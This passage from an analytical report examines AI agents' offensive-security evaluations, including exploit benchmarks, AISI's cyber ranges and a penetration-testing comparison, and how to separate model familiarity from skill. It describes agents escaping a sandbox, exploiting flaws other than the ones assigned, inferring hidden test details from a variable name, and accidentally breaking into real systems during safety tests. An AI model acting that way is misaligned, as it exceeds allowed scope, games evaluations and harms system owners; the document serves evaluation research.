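| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), only seven of the challenges were Elite, and the agents had no access to the public internet.

Not all of the 86 successes involved zero-days. FrontierCyber includes some old software versions with published flaws, for which the agent has to develop its own exploit. Irregular labels these challenges separately, but the September totals include them. Instance recall could have helped with some of these challenges.

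Most of Astra's lead over Sol probably comes from skill. Both models come from the same developer and faced the same products, so a large difference in familiarity is unlikely, although Astra may have remembered more. Another result suggests that product knowledge alone is not enough. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Zhipu AI, solved no FrontierCyber challenges, although it had presumably read a great deal about products such as PostgreSQL. It inspected source code and built its own tools but never completed an attack.

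### Why Hard challenges were not harder than Medium ones

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate crept up from Easy to Hard. Chance could explain both patterns. There were 219 challenges below the Elite band. However Irregular divided them, the 95% margin of error on the difference between Astra's Medium and Hard results can't be smaller than this:

1.96 × (√(0.30 × 0.70) + √(0.39 × 0.61)) / √219 ≈ 0.125

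The margin is 12.5 percentage points, which exceeds the observed difference of 9. The true margin is larger still, because some of the 219 challenges were Easy and several may involve the same product.

The bands seem to reflect real differences in difficulty. Astra's success rate fell by 33 points from Easy to Medium, which is hard to attribute to chance. If Elite challenges were no harder for Astra than Hard ones, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven Elite challenges. Sol would have had a 27% chance, so its failures are very weak evidence that Elite challenges are harder.

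Success might not fall steadily from band to band, even with thousands of challenges, because the prediction combines properties that affect an agent in different ways. Strong protections make an attack harder regardless of what the agent knows, but past scrutiny and exposed source code also affect how familiar the agent is with the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larch gets 4 difficulty points for past scrutiny and 1 for its protections, a total of 5. An obscure file converter that nobody has examined gets 0 for scrutiny and 3 for protections, a total of 3. These scores rank Larch as the harder target, but if the agent's familiarity with Larch reduces the difficulty by 3 points, Larch drops to 2 and is the easier one. A suite with many such products in its Hard band could produce results like Astra's.

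Familiarity isn't the only possible reason for a poor prediction. Irregular uses properties that matter to human attackers, and some of the work may be much easier for agents. Reading half a million lines of code, for example, takes a person months. Irregular could investigate the role of familiarity by checking whether agents beat the predictions most often on the products with the longest public records. It would need to use the predictions it made before adjusting them to fit the models' results.

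### The same product with its protections on and off

A phone and a database in FrontierCyber differ in both familiarity and defences, while *ExploitGym* varies only the defences. Wang and colleagues collected 898 known vulnerabilities in popular software: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, then has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs the attacker's code.

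With the protections off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The researchers then repeated the successful cases with standard protections on:

| Software | Protections switched on | Mythos Preview, off → on | GPT-5.5, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | Random memory layout; a check for overwritten data | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
| V8 | Random memory layout; the V8 sandbox | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
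| Linux kernel | Random memory layout; limits on what ordinary users can reach | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| All | | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 |

Mythos Preview lost just over 70% of its successes and GPT-5.5 just over 80%. Of the other five models, only GPT-5.4 kept any, three out of 54. Wang and colleagues report combined results for the protections in each row, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributed.

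A difference in familiarity cannot explain these losses, but luck probably explains part of them. Each agent made one attempt at each flaw, and some successes would not have happened again even with the protections off. Because Wang and colleagues turned the protections on and repeated only the successful cases, luck could lower the second count but not raise it. If Mythos Preview could repeat a hypothetical 80% of its unprotected successes, about 126 would be expected to succeed again without protections, and a fall from 126 to 45 would be a loss of 64%. Repeating the cases with the protections off would have measured this effect.

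Familiarity may also affect how well an agent copes with protections. Some agents escaped the V8 sandbox with methods that people had already published for V8. A model that knows a popular product may also know published ways around its defences, which wouldn't exist for a custom-built defence. *ExploitGym* can't show how much this matters, because its targets are all well-known software. Researchers would have to switch the same protections on and off in unfamiliar programs and see whether agents lost a larger share of their successes than they do in well-known ones.

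It also matters which flaw an agent used in this test. Mythos Preview captured the flag 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it exploited a different flaw from the one supplied. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210 captures. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, partly because agents may already know of other flaws in old versions. In most of the cases they inspected, the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the original one, but agents can also recall flaws they already know. OpenAI reports that Astra, after failing with the V8 flaw it was given in *EXPLOITBENCH*, recalled a different one from a later year and exploited that instead.

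### Zero-days and what the model already knew

A zero-day, like the undisclosed flaws in the tests by Heldt and colleagues, rules out instance recall but not product knowledge. A rare exception is a flaw that a model could remember because someone had publicly reported it as an ordinary bug without noticing that it was a security problem. During the September evaluation, Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database and developed an exploit that ran its own code on the server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest. The faulty code had probably existed for some time, so the model may have seen it in training.

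OpenAI's experts gave Astra two harder targets, a widely used, hardened browser and a widely used, hardened operating-system kernel. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. The agent had source code, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the result as a full compromise that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the kernel, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

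Like *ExploitGym*, the browser result compares the same product under weaker and stronger protections, but on a smaller scale. The extra 12 hours don't reflect all the difficulty the stronger protections add, because the agent already had a working attack to adapt.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests of Astra. The two findings may be compatible, since OpenAI's agent could search the web and the developers may define "hardened" differently. Web access could have supplied details of past attacks on the same browser, though it would not have revealed an unknown flaw.

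Some of the finds depended heavily on what the models learned about the target during the run. In its earlier evaluation, Sol found a zero-day in several current phones that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. It listed the apps on the phone, then downloaded and took apart the components that handled downloads, media and copied text. Astra also examined a phone's internal software components before finding a way to alter text messages without permission. Phone makers often keep the source code of such components private, so the models may have known the operating system well but these parts poorly.

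An agent can also get useful information from a product's public development record during the task. Irregular asked Sol to escape from a restricted environment for running programs. In the public source code, the agent found a repair that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It suspected that the repair fixed a security flaw still present in the installed version, and it completed the attack five hours after the repair appeared. The official release containing the repair came out four days later. No model could have learned about this flaw in training, but the public code gave the agent a clue that it wouldn't have had if the developers had kept their code and repairs private.

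Keeping a program private protects it less once an attacker has a copy. OpenAI tested this with SRE-Bench, which asks agents to work out what 262 program files do without the source code. The files were built from 19 privately developed programs. Astra completed every objective for 99.2% of the files within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. This result suggests that the strongest agents can learn much of what they need to know about an unfamiliar program while working on it, although understanding a program is not the same as breaking into it. An outsider who can only send requests to a company's server cannot study the program this way.

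### Why a count of zero-days is not a success rate

Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the AI model Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days across major operating systems. It also describes four zero-days that the security company Forescout found with AI in OpenNDS, a program that manages access to public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers had missed one of these flaws when they earlier analysed the code by hand.

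These findings matter to the people who run the software, but they don't show how often an agent succeeds. Calculating a success rate would require the number of programs the agent examined, including those where it found nothing, and the number of attempts it made on each. As with the 2,849 smart contracts, nobody knows how many flaws the programs contained.

The total number of findings may not measure the work of a single model. noze's *GLM-5.3* counted 2,436 findings on Zhipu AI's public register in August 2026, across 269 open-source projects. One partner company had submitted 1,364 of them, and several university and company teams had contributed others. Only 53 had been disclosed, so outsiders could check very few.

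Counts of discovered zero-days are particularly misleading about the effect of familiarity, because developers mostly search popular open-source software. Suppose a developer's agent finds a usable zero-day in 1,000 of 10,000 popular programs and in five of 10 private ones. Almost all the finds are in popular software, although the agent's success rate was five times as high on private programs. Reported zero-days in popular products show that popularity and years of scrutiny do not make a product safe from AI agents, but they do not show that popular products are easier for agents to attack.

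OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, so success rates can be calculated. The targets are programs that run other code, read files or control outgoing network traffic, and OpenAI says all but one of the flaws involved are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. With so few targets, the 95% interval for Astra's 45% success rate runs from about 27% to 65%. Astra broke four of the five programs that run other code but only five of the 14 that read files, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of targets. OpenAI supplied the source code for every target.

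## Hardened and custom-built networks

Each company network connects many products in its own way, so tests on whole networks include an unfamiliar arrangement that tests on a single phone or database lack. An attacker may get in through a flaw in one product or through a mistake someone made in connecting two secure products.

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute then built its own ranges because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and did little to represent a defender's monitoring. Building a range privately also reduces the risk of contamination.

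### The Last Ones, a weakly defended network

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network with weak defences. AISI deliberately left a 32-step route through it, from first exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

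In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole route, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one was better on this range.

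A planted route favours agents that know how company networks usually fail. SpecterOps, a security company that helps AISI design and build ranges, advertises its scenarios in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* as "proven attack paths from actual engagements", each with a known way to complete it. If the steps in The Last Ones come from such engagements, security professionals have seen most of them before and have probably written about many. A model could then recognise the individual steps without any memory of the network.

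The range also had no defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI built Zero Energy to answer that question. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and has no planted route to the goal. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

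The network has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research departments. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software. Each agent started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI's only instruction was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research department's main administrator account. The agents had no internet access.

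AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Help Net Security gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run solved the range in 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens. Several news reports said that the model had solved the range in about five hours, which was the time for its fastest run.

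The range took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 74% on its success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, for a lower bound of 72%. These bounds apply only to Zero Energy, which is a single example of a hardened network. All 23 runs attacked the same machines with the same settings, and if they all relied on one weakness, fixing it might have stopped every run.

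### What made the attack easier

The most serious caveat is that a mistake in the range's router settings allowed the agents to reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as though an attacker were already inside. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside the network, but provide little evidence of whether they could have got in. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test outside and inside starting positions separately.

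The mistake is a small piece of evidence that agents can exploit unfamiliar flaws. It existed only in this network, no public catalogue listed it, and AISI's own review had missed it, but the agents still exploited it.

Zero Energy also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A median run lasted between 15 and 43 hours, long enough for a real team to notice the agent and cut it off. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy may not extend to avoiding detection. In September 2026, Irregular measured average success of 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol on its evasion challenges, although Astra had improved to 100% on the challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws.

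AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets on a running computer. Attackers often steal these secrets to move through a network, so turning off Credential Guard could have made a large difference. In *ExploitGym*, switching on standard protections removed more than 70% of Mythos Preview's successes, though those were different protections on single programs.

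The machines also lacked security patches issued from September onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the machines may still have had some flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. The agents could not look these flaws up without internet access, but they could have found them independently.

The network also differed from a real company's in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage accounts. It had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may have been more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

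AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their performance. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real hardened companies, because the router, the missing defenders and the disabled protections all made this network easier to attack. The models were also tested without the misuse safeguards that their public versions have. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

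### Hardened, but built from familiar parts

Zero Energy consists largely of standard Windows products, so it belongs with the fully updated smartphone, not with the bank's in-house payment system.

Microsoft introduced Active Directory more than 25 years ago. Its manuals are public, and researchers have written at length about how companies misconfigure it and how attackers exploit those mistakes. AISI says the agents used knowledge of operating-system internals, cryptography and network protocols. They could have learned some of this by experimenting on the range, but they had no internet access, so much of their product knowledge about Windows must have come from training.

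The agents also worked from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers that comes with many tools for examining Windows networks. These tools alone were not enough to solve the range, since AISI reports that the agents built new tools and repaired existing ones.

The arrangement was unfamiliar because no model could have read about these three account systems, their settings or a route between them. The evaluators did not know of a route either, so instance recall of a solution was impossible. The agents had to form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test them and combine what they learned from different machines, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. This is strong evidence that the best agents can work out an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar products.

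Zero Energy does not show what would happen if the products themselves were unfamiliar. Suppose the ferry company's head office runs on Active Directory, while a rival uses a login system that its own engineers wrote 15 years ago. An agent attacking the rival would not know how the system stores passwords or which settings people often get wrong, and Kali would have no tools made for it. But the rival's system would also not have had the outside scrutiny that Microsoft's products receive. Zero Energy does not indicate which effect would be larger.

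GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports, but never solved Zero Energy. Sol had presumably also learned a great deal about Windows, so this failure is further evidence that familiarity is not enough. The two ranges differ in their defences and in whether they contain a planted route, so Sol's results can't show which difference caused the failure.

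### Why Irregular reached a different conclusion

In Irregular's September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets or FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, but it solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra between the two evaluations cannot explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra took part in both.

The most likely explanation is that the two organisations used "hardened" to mean different things. In many of Irregular's challenges, the agent has to defeat the protections of a single product, such as a phone or a database. An attacker on a network has many more places to look for weaknesses, including the connections between products.

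Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-defended product has a 5% chance of containing a weakness that the agent can find and use. On a network with 40 such products or connections, the chance that at least one has a usable weakness is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the agent needs three steps to reach its goal and has 40 independent possibilities at each, it has an 87% chance of completing each step and about a 66% chance (0.87³) of completing all three. An agent that would usually fail against a single product would therefore usually succeed against the network. Real weaknesses are not independent, and good administrators limit how many connections an attacker can reach, so the advantage would often be smaller.

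OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its threshold for Critical cyber capability. A model reaches the threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Most FrontierCyber challenges are closer to the first description, while Zero Energy is closer to the second.

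Test conditions may account for some of the remaining difference. Zero Energy might not have met Irregular's standard for a fully hardened target, because Credential Guard was off and recent patches were missing. GPT-6 Astra also needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve it, so a shorter time limit could have turned many of its successes into failures.

Familiarity does not explain the disagreement well, because phones, popular databases and Windows are all well documented. Neither evaluation shows how well these agents would do against a hardened, custom-built system.

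### Custom protocols and industrial equipment

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* has the most direct evidence on unfamiliar components. It describes private challenges that require agents to analyse custom network protocols (rules for exchanging messages between programs) and encryption methods that exist nowhere else. Others require combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. On the hardest group of challenges, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

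The tasks within each group stayed the same throughout, and Irregular kept their designs private. If the designs stayed out of the training data, the models did not become more familiar with them, so the improvement must have had other causes. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data and improvements to the harness. Knowledge of attack techniques probably helped too, because a new encryption method can still contain a well-known kind of mistake.

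This is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone does not stop a capable agent. It is weaker evidence of how much unfamiliarity reduces an agent's success rate. Irregular gives one score for the whole group, so the models may have done much worse than 60% on the custom protocols and much better on other tasks. There are also no matching challenges with well-known protocols for comparison.

Each challenge is a self-contained puzzle that an expert designed to test a particular skill, which makes it easier in at least that respect than attacking a real custom system. A company's private protocol may have grown over many years, and an outsider may see only a small part of its traffic. In the same 2025 article, Irregular observed that models struggled in larger, less orderly environments, where they lost track of what they had learned or failed to change course when a plan stopped working. The long,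 successful runs on Zero Energy suggest that this limitation is now much less severe, at least on familiar software.

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system, the computers that operate physical equipment. In May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval about 11% to 60%). The same version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few runs, chance could explain the difference.

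Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. Much industrial equipment is sold to many plants and comes with public manuals, so an industrial target may be familiar to a model. It may also be both less familiar than an office network and less well defended, in which case the unfamiliarity would lower the success rate while the weaker defenses would raise it.

AISI's search of its own research platform is closer to a test on a custom-built system. AISI reports that the search found problems including a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. However, the platform runs on a commercial cloud service that the models probably knew well, and the staff directing the search had inside access. AISI did not count how often the models failed.

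Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey on industrial systems by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, concludes that AI-assisted scanning has made it unsafe for plant operators to rely on attackers overlooking obscure equipment. In the survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices.

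A device can be obscure because it is hard to find or because few people understand it, and scanning overcomes only the first obstacle. The survey responses do not show that AI agents understood unusual equipment well enough to attack it without an existing exploit. Many of the devices had never been properly hardened, so attackers may have needed very little knowledge of them.

### Agents and human testers on a live network

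*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) compared agents with people at penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The target was the computer science network of a large research university, which had not been built for a test. It had about 8,000 machines. Most ran Unix-based systems, and the rest included a few Windows machines and various small embedded devices.

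Ten professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers also tested six existing agent systems and ARTEMIS, a new harness in which one agent supervises others and a separate component checks their findings. One version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The professionals and the agents all started with the access of an ordinary student.

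The overall score rewarded severe vulnerabilities and technically difficult attacks:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
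| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third if ranked only by the number of valid findings. The other three agent systems found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early.

False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 findings in total, of which seven (32%) were invalid, while the ten professionals submitted 71, of which two (3%) were invalid. Someone using ARTEMIS to test a network would have to spend time checking its reports, although an attacker may not mind a false lead that takes little effort to try. ARTEMIS also had trouble with programs that require a graphical interface.

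The software on the university's network was mostly of familiar types, but its arrangement was specific to the university. Like Zero Energy, the study therefore tested a new combination of known parts, though with older models and on a network with real users. The university had ordinary security rules, including regular scans and strict patching. One of its IT staff watched the logs for problems during the agents' runs, but the study did not test whether agents could evade a team actively trying to stop them.

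In the study, GPT-5 scored 19.4 with CyAgent and 53.2 with ARTEMIS. The model had the same prior knowledge from training in both cases, so apart from luck, the difference must come from the harness and the longer running time, as CyAgent stopped after less than two hours. On the Cybench puzzles, where long-term planning matters less, GPT-5 scored 46% with CyAgent and 49% with ARTEMIS.

The second comparison involves the highest-scoring professional, who had investigated the university's public-facing systems extensively before the official start. Lin and colleagues say this familiarity sped up the person's progress. It was knowledge of one particular network, which no model could have learned from manuals. But the same person may also have been the most skilled tester, and with only one such case, the study can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of skill.

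Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the network contained. Together, the professionals found 49 distinct ones, most of which were found by only one or two people, which suggests that many more remained. The best individual found 13, about a quarter of the known total. An agent could therefore do well without finding the same flaws as a person, and missing a particular flaw is weak evidence about its ability.

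Lin and colleagues put the running cost of one ARTEMIS version at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Costs this low weaken the protection that an unfamiliar network gets from being slow to learn. If such a network required ten times as many tokens as Zero Energy, the median run at GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token would cost $1,680, about as much as 28 hours of a professional's time. Many attackers could afford that, provided that using more tokens let the agent learn what it didn't already know.

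### What disclosed intrusions add

Published accounts of real break-ins, like counts of zero-days, do not give a success rate. They leave out failed and undetected attacks, and popular products often appear in them simply because most organisations use those products.

*Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks that involved well-known products and methods. In June 2026, an intruder with stolen login details used a script, probably written with AI, to collect information about a company's Active Directory accounts. The security company Huntress considered the attack a familiar kind of theft with some help from AI. Another company, Sygnia, investigated an AI-assisted attack on a large system hosted by Amazon Web Services. The attacker went from first access to widespread control in about 72 hours without zero-days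 or new malware.

GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that used an AI model, became public in 2025. According to Irregular, people still chose the targets and checked the model's work, which sometimes included vulnerabilities that did not exist. Such errors would be harder to catch on a custom-built system, where the attackers could not compare the model's claims with public documentation.

Agents have also broken into real systems by accident during safety tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models did so after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents under test exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used product during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

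## How to design tests that separate knowledge from skill

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on *EXPLOITBENCH*, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score, and cited a task that Astra solved by recalling a different flaw.

Some argue that a test should measure what an agent can work out, so success from memory shouldn't count toward its score. The Frontier Model Forum takes roughly this view when it contrasts exposure to published solutions with "genuine capability development". The counterargument is that real attackers also target popular software. An agent that remembers how to break an old version of V8 endangers everyone who still runs that version, even if it couldn't have worked out the attack itself.

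### Harm today and ability on new systems

The two sides are answering different questions. The reply is about the harm an agent could do to systems in use today, which is a sum over all those systems:

expected harm = Σ (chance of an attack on the system) × (agent's chance of success) × (damage if it succeeds)

Familiarity belongs in this sum because it affects the agent's chance of success. The objection is about S₀, which is how well the agent would do against a system it knows nothing about.

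Agents can rank differently on the two questions. In an invented example, agent A succeeds against 50% of familiar targets and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while agent B succeeds against 40% and 38%. If 80% of attacks hit familiar targets and every success does equal damage, A succeeds in 44% of attacks and B in about 40%. A is then more dangerous overall, but B is the greater threat to a bank that runs in-house software. B would become more dangerous overall if more than 36% of attacks hit unfamiliar targets.

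The reply doesn't justify counting every kind of memory. An agent that remembers a benchmark's flag gains nothing against a real system. A remembered exploit adds to expected harm only where owners have not installed the patch, and browsers that update themselves leave few unpatched copies to attack. *EXPLOITBENCH* gives its 41 flaws equal weight, regardless of how many vulnerable copies remain in use. Knowledge of the product also helps against fully patched systems, so any estimate of harm today should include it.

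### What each remedy removes and costs

One remedy is to test agents on new flaws instead of old ones. OpenAI assembled 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found and used two zero-days. Instance recall can't explain these results unless details of the flaws were public before their disclosure. But the models are still familiar with V8, so the new set measures skill and product knowledge together. It will also go out of date, because the next model's training data may describe all 20 flaws.

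A private test set keeps the tasks and solutions off the public web. This prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the model may still know the products involved. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there and trust the developer not to train on them.

Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, could not reliably determine whether an agent had found the intended flaw. OpenAI reported an improved method to the maintainers. Outsiders could not have caught such an error in a private test. They would have even less access to the classified benchmarking process that US agencies had to set up by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills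 are outgrowing the tests*.

Private tests can still leak information at run time. In a biology test that used private data, OpenAI asked models to identify working protein designs from groups of five, without telling them that each group contained exactly one. Some development versions of its models inferred the number from the name of a variable in the test environment.

Marker strings, often called canaries, are an easier precaution. Test designers put the same long random string in every file, so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. The string can also be used to test a model's memory, since a model that can complete it from the first half has almost certainly trained on a marked file. However, markers work only if developers filter for them, and they fail when someone publishes a solution without the string. They also don't remove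 product knowledge, because a developer who excludes a marked challenge about Larch can still train on Larch's source code, manual and years of public discussion, none of which carry the marker.

Newly written targets can remove product knowledge as well, but they take a long time to build. Zero Energy took AISI five months, Engadget reports, even though it used mostly standard Windows products. A language model could write the targets faster, but its code might follow the patterns of popular software and be more familiar to the agent than it looks.

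New targets are also harder to score fairly. Nobody knows every flaw in a realistic system, so a grader with a fixed list may reject a real discovery as a false alarm. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., 2026) recommends that experts periodically review findings that match nothing on the list and add the valid ones. This is especially important when comparing familiar and new targets, because the list for a popular product can draw on years of public reports, while the list for a new one contains only the flaws that the test's designers planted or noticed. Without the review, agents would probably lose more credit on the new targets, and familiarity would seem to help more than it does.

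Finally, evaluators can retire a test once its answers become public. They can also retire one when models score too highly for it to show further progress, as OpenAI did with its internal capture-the-flag challenges and *CVE-Bench*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, claimed that his agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, according to Constantin. High scores alone don't show whether they came from memory or skill. Retiring a test breaks the record of progress over time unless evaluators first run the old and new tests on the same models.

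### Training on tasks like the test

These remedies do little when a developer trains models on tasks that resemble the evaluation. Developers can improve agents by having them practise on many automatically scored tasks, and hacking puzzles suit this well. An agent might attempt thousands of short challenges in training before attempting a private one it has never seen. It would not remember the program or its flaw, but it would know how such puzzles work. For example, it could assume that a solution exists and that the author put the flaw somewhere an agent could find it.

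An agent that practices finding flaws in puzzles gains some real skill, which should help it with other programs. It also learns to assume that a solution exists, which helps only in tests. A real system may have no flaw to find, and an agent that keeps trying wastes tokens and risks detection.

Evaluators can look for this problem by changing the test format. FrontierCyber and Zero Energy partly do this because they have no planted flaw. A test could also include targets with no known flaw, to see whether the agent gives up sensibly or reports flaws that do not exist.

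A stricter check is to keep a whole type of task out of training. OpenAI does something similar when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. For hacking, a developer could exclude all tasks with custom network protocols from training and test the agent on them afterwards. Suppose its success rate rises from 40% to 70% on the types of task it practised and from 40% to 50% on custom protocols. If the two groups were equally difficult to improve on, only about a third of the gain would have carried over. (These figures are also invented.)

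Outsiders can't run this check without knowing what the developer trained on. After publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added notes on which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Similar notes for hacking tests would make their scores easier to interpret.

### A matched comparison

To measure the value of product knowledge, an evaluator needs pairs of targets that differ only in how much the model could have learned about them. The evaluator could start with a flaw in the web framework Larch that became public after the model's training cutoff. Programmers would then write a new framework with the same flaw. It would do the same job as Larch, in the same language and at a similar size, but with its own structure and names.

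Using a natural flaw prevents the shortcut GLM-5.3 took with planted flaws. The model has not read about the flaw in either framework, so instance recall should not affect the result. The difference in success rates then estimates Sₚ − S₀, the contribution of product knowledge.

Both frameworks should have the same protections, and the agent should start with the same access to each. Equal access is easy to get wrong in a new environment, as AISI's router mistake showed. The agent should also get the source code for both or for neither, and equally detailed descriptions of the flaw. Ready-made tools such as Metasploit may contain exploits for Larch but not for the new framework. Evaluators should remove these tools if they want to measure the model's own knowledge, but leave them in if they want to estimate harm today, because attackers have them too.

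The token and time limits must also match. The effect of familiarity depends on these limits, so the evaluator should record success at several points during each run. Conde and colleagues also recommend tracking discoveries over time, but for the more practical purpose of finding out when further running is no longer worthwhile.

The evaluator can check in two ways whether the pair is well matched. Before the test, the evaluator can ask the model about each framework without giving it any tools. The answers should show detailed knowledge of Larch and no specific knowledge of the new framework. The evaluator can also ask human testers who have used neither framework to attack both. If the testers do much better on one, the frameworks differ in difficulty as well as in how familiar they are to the model.

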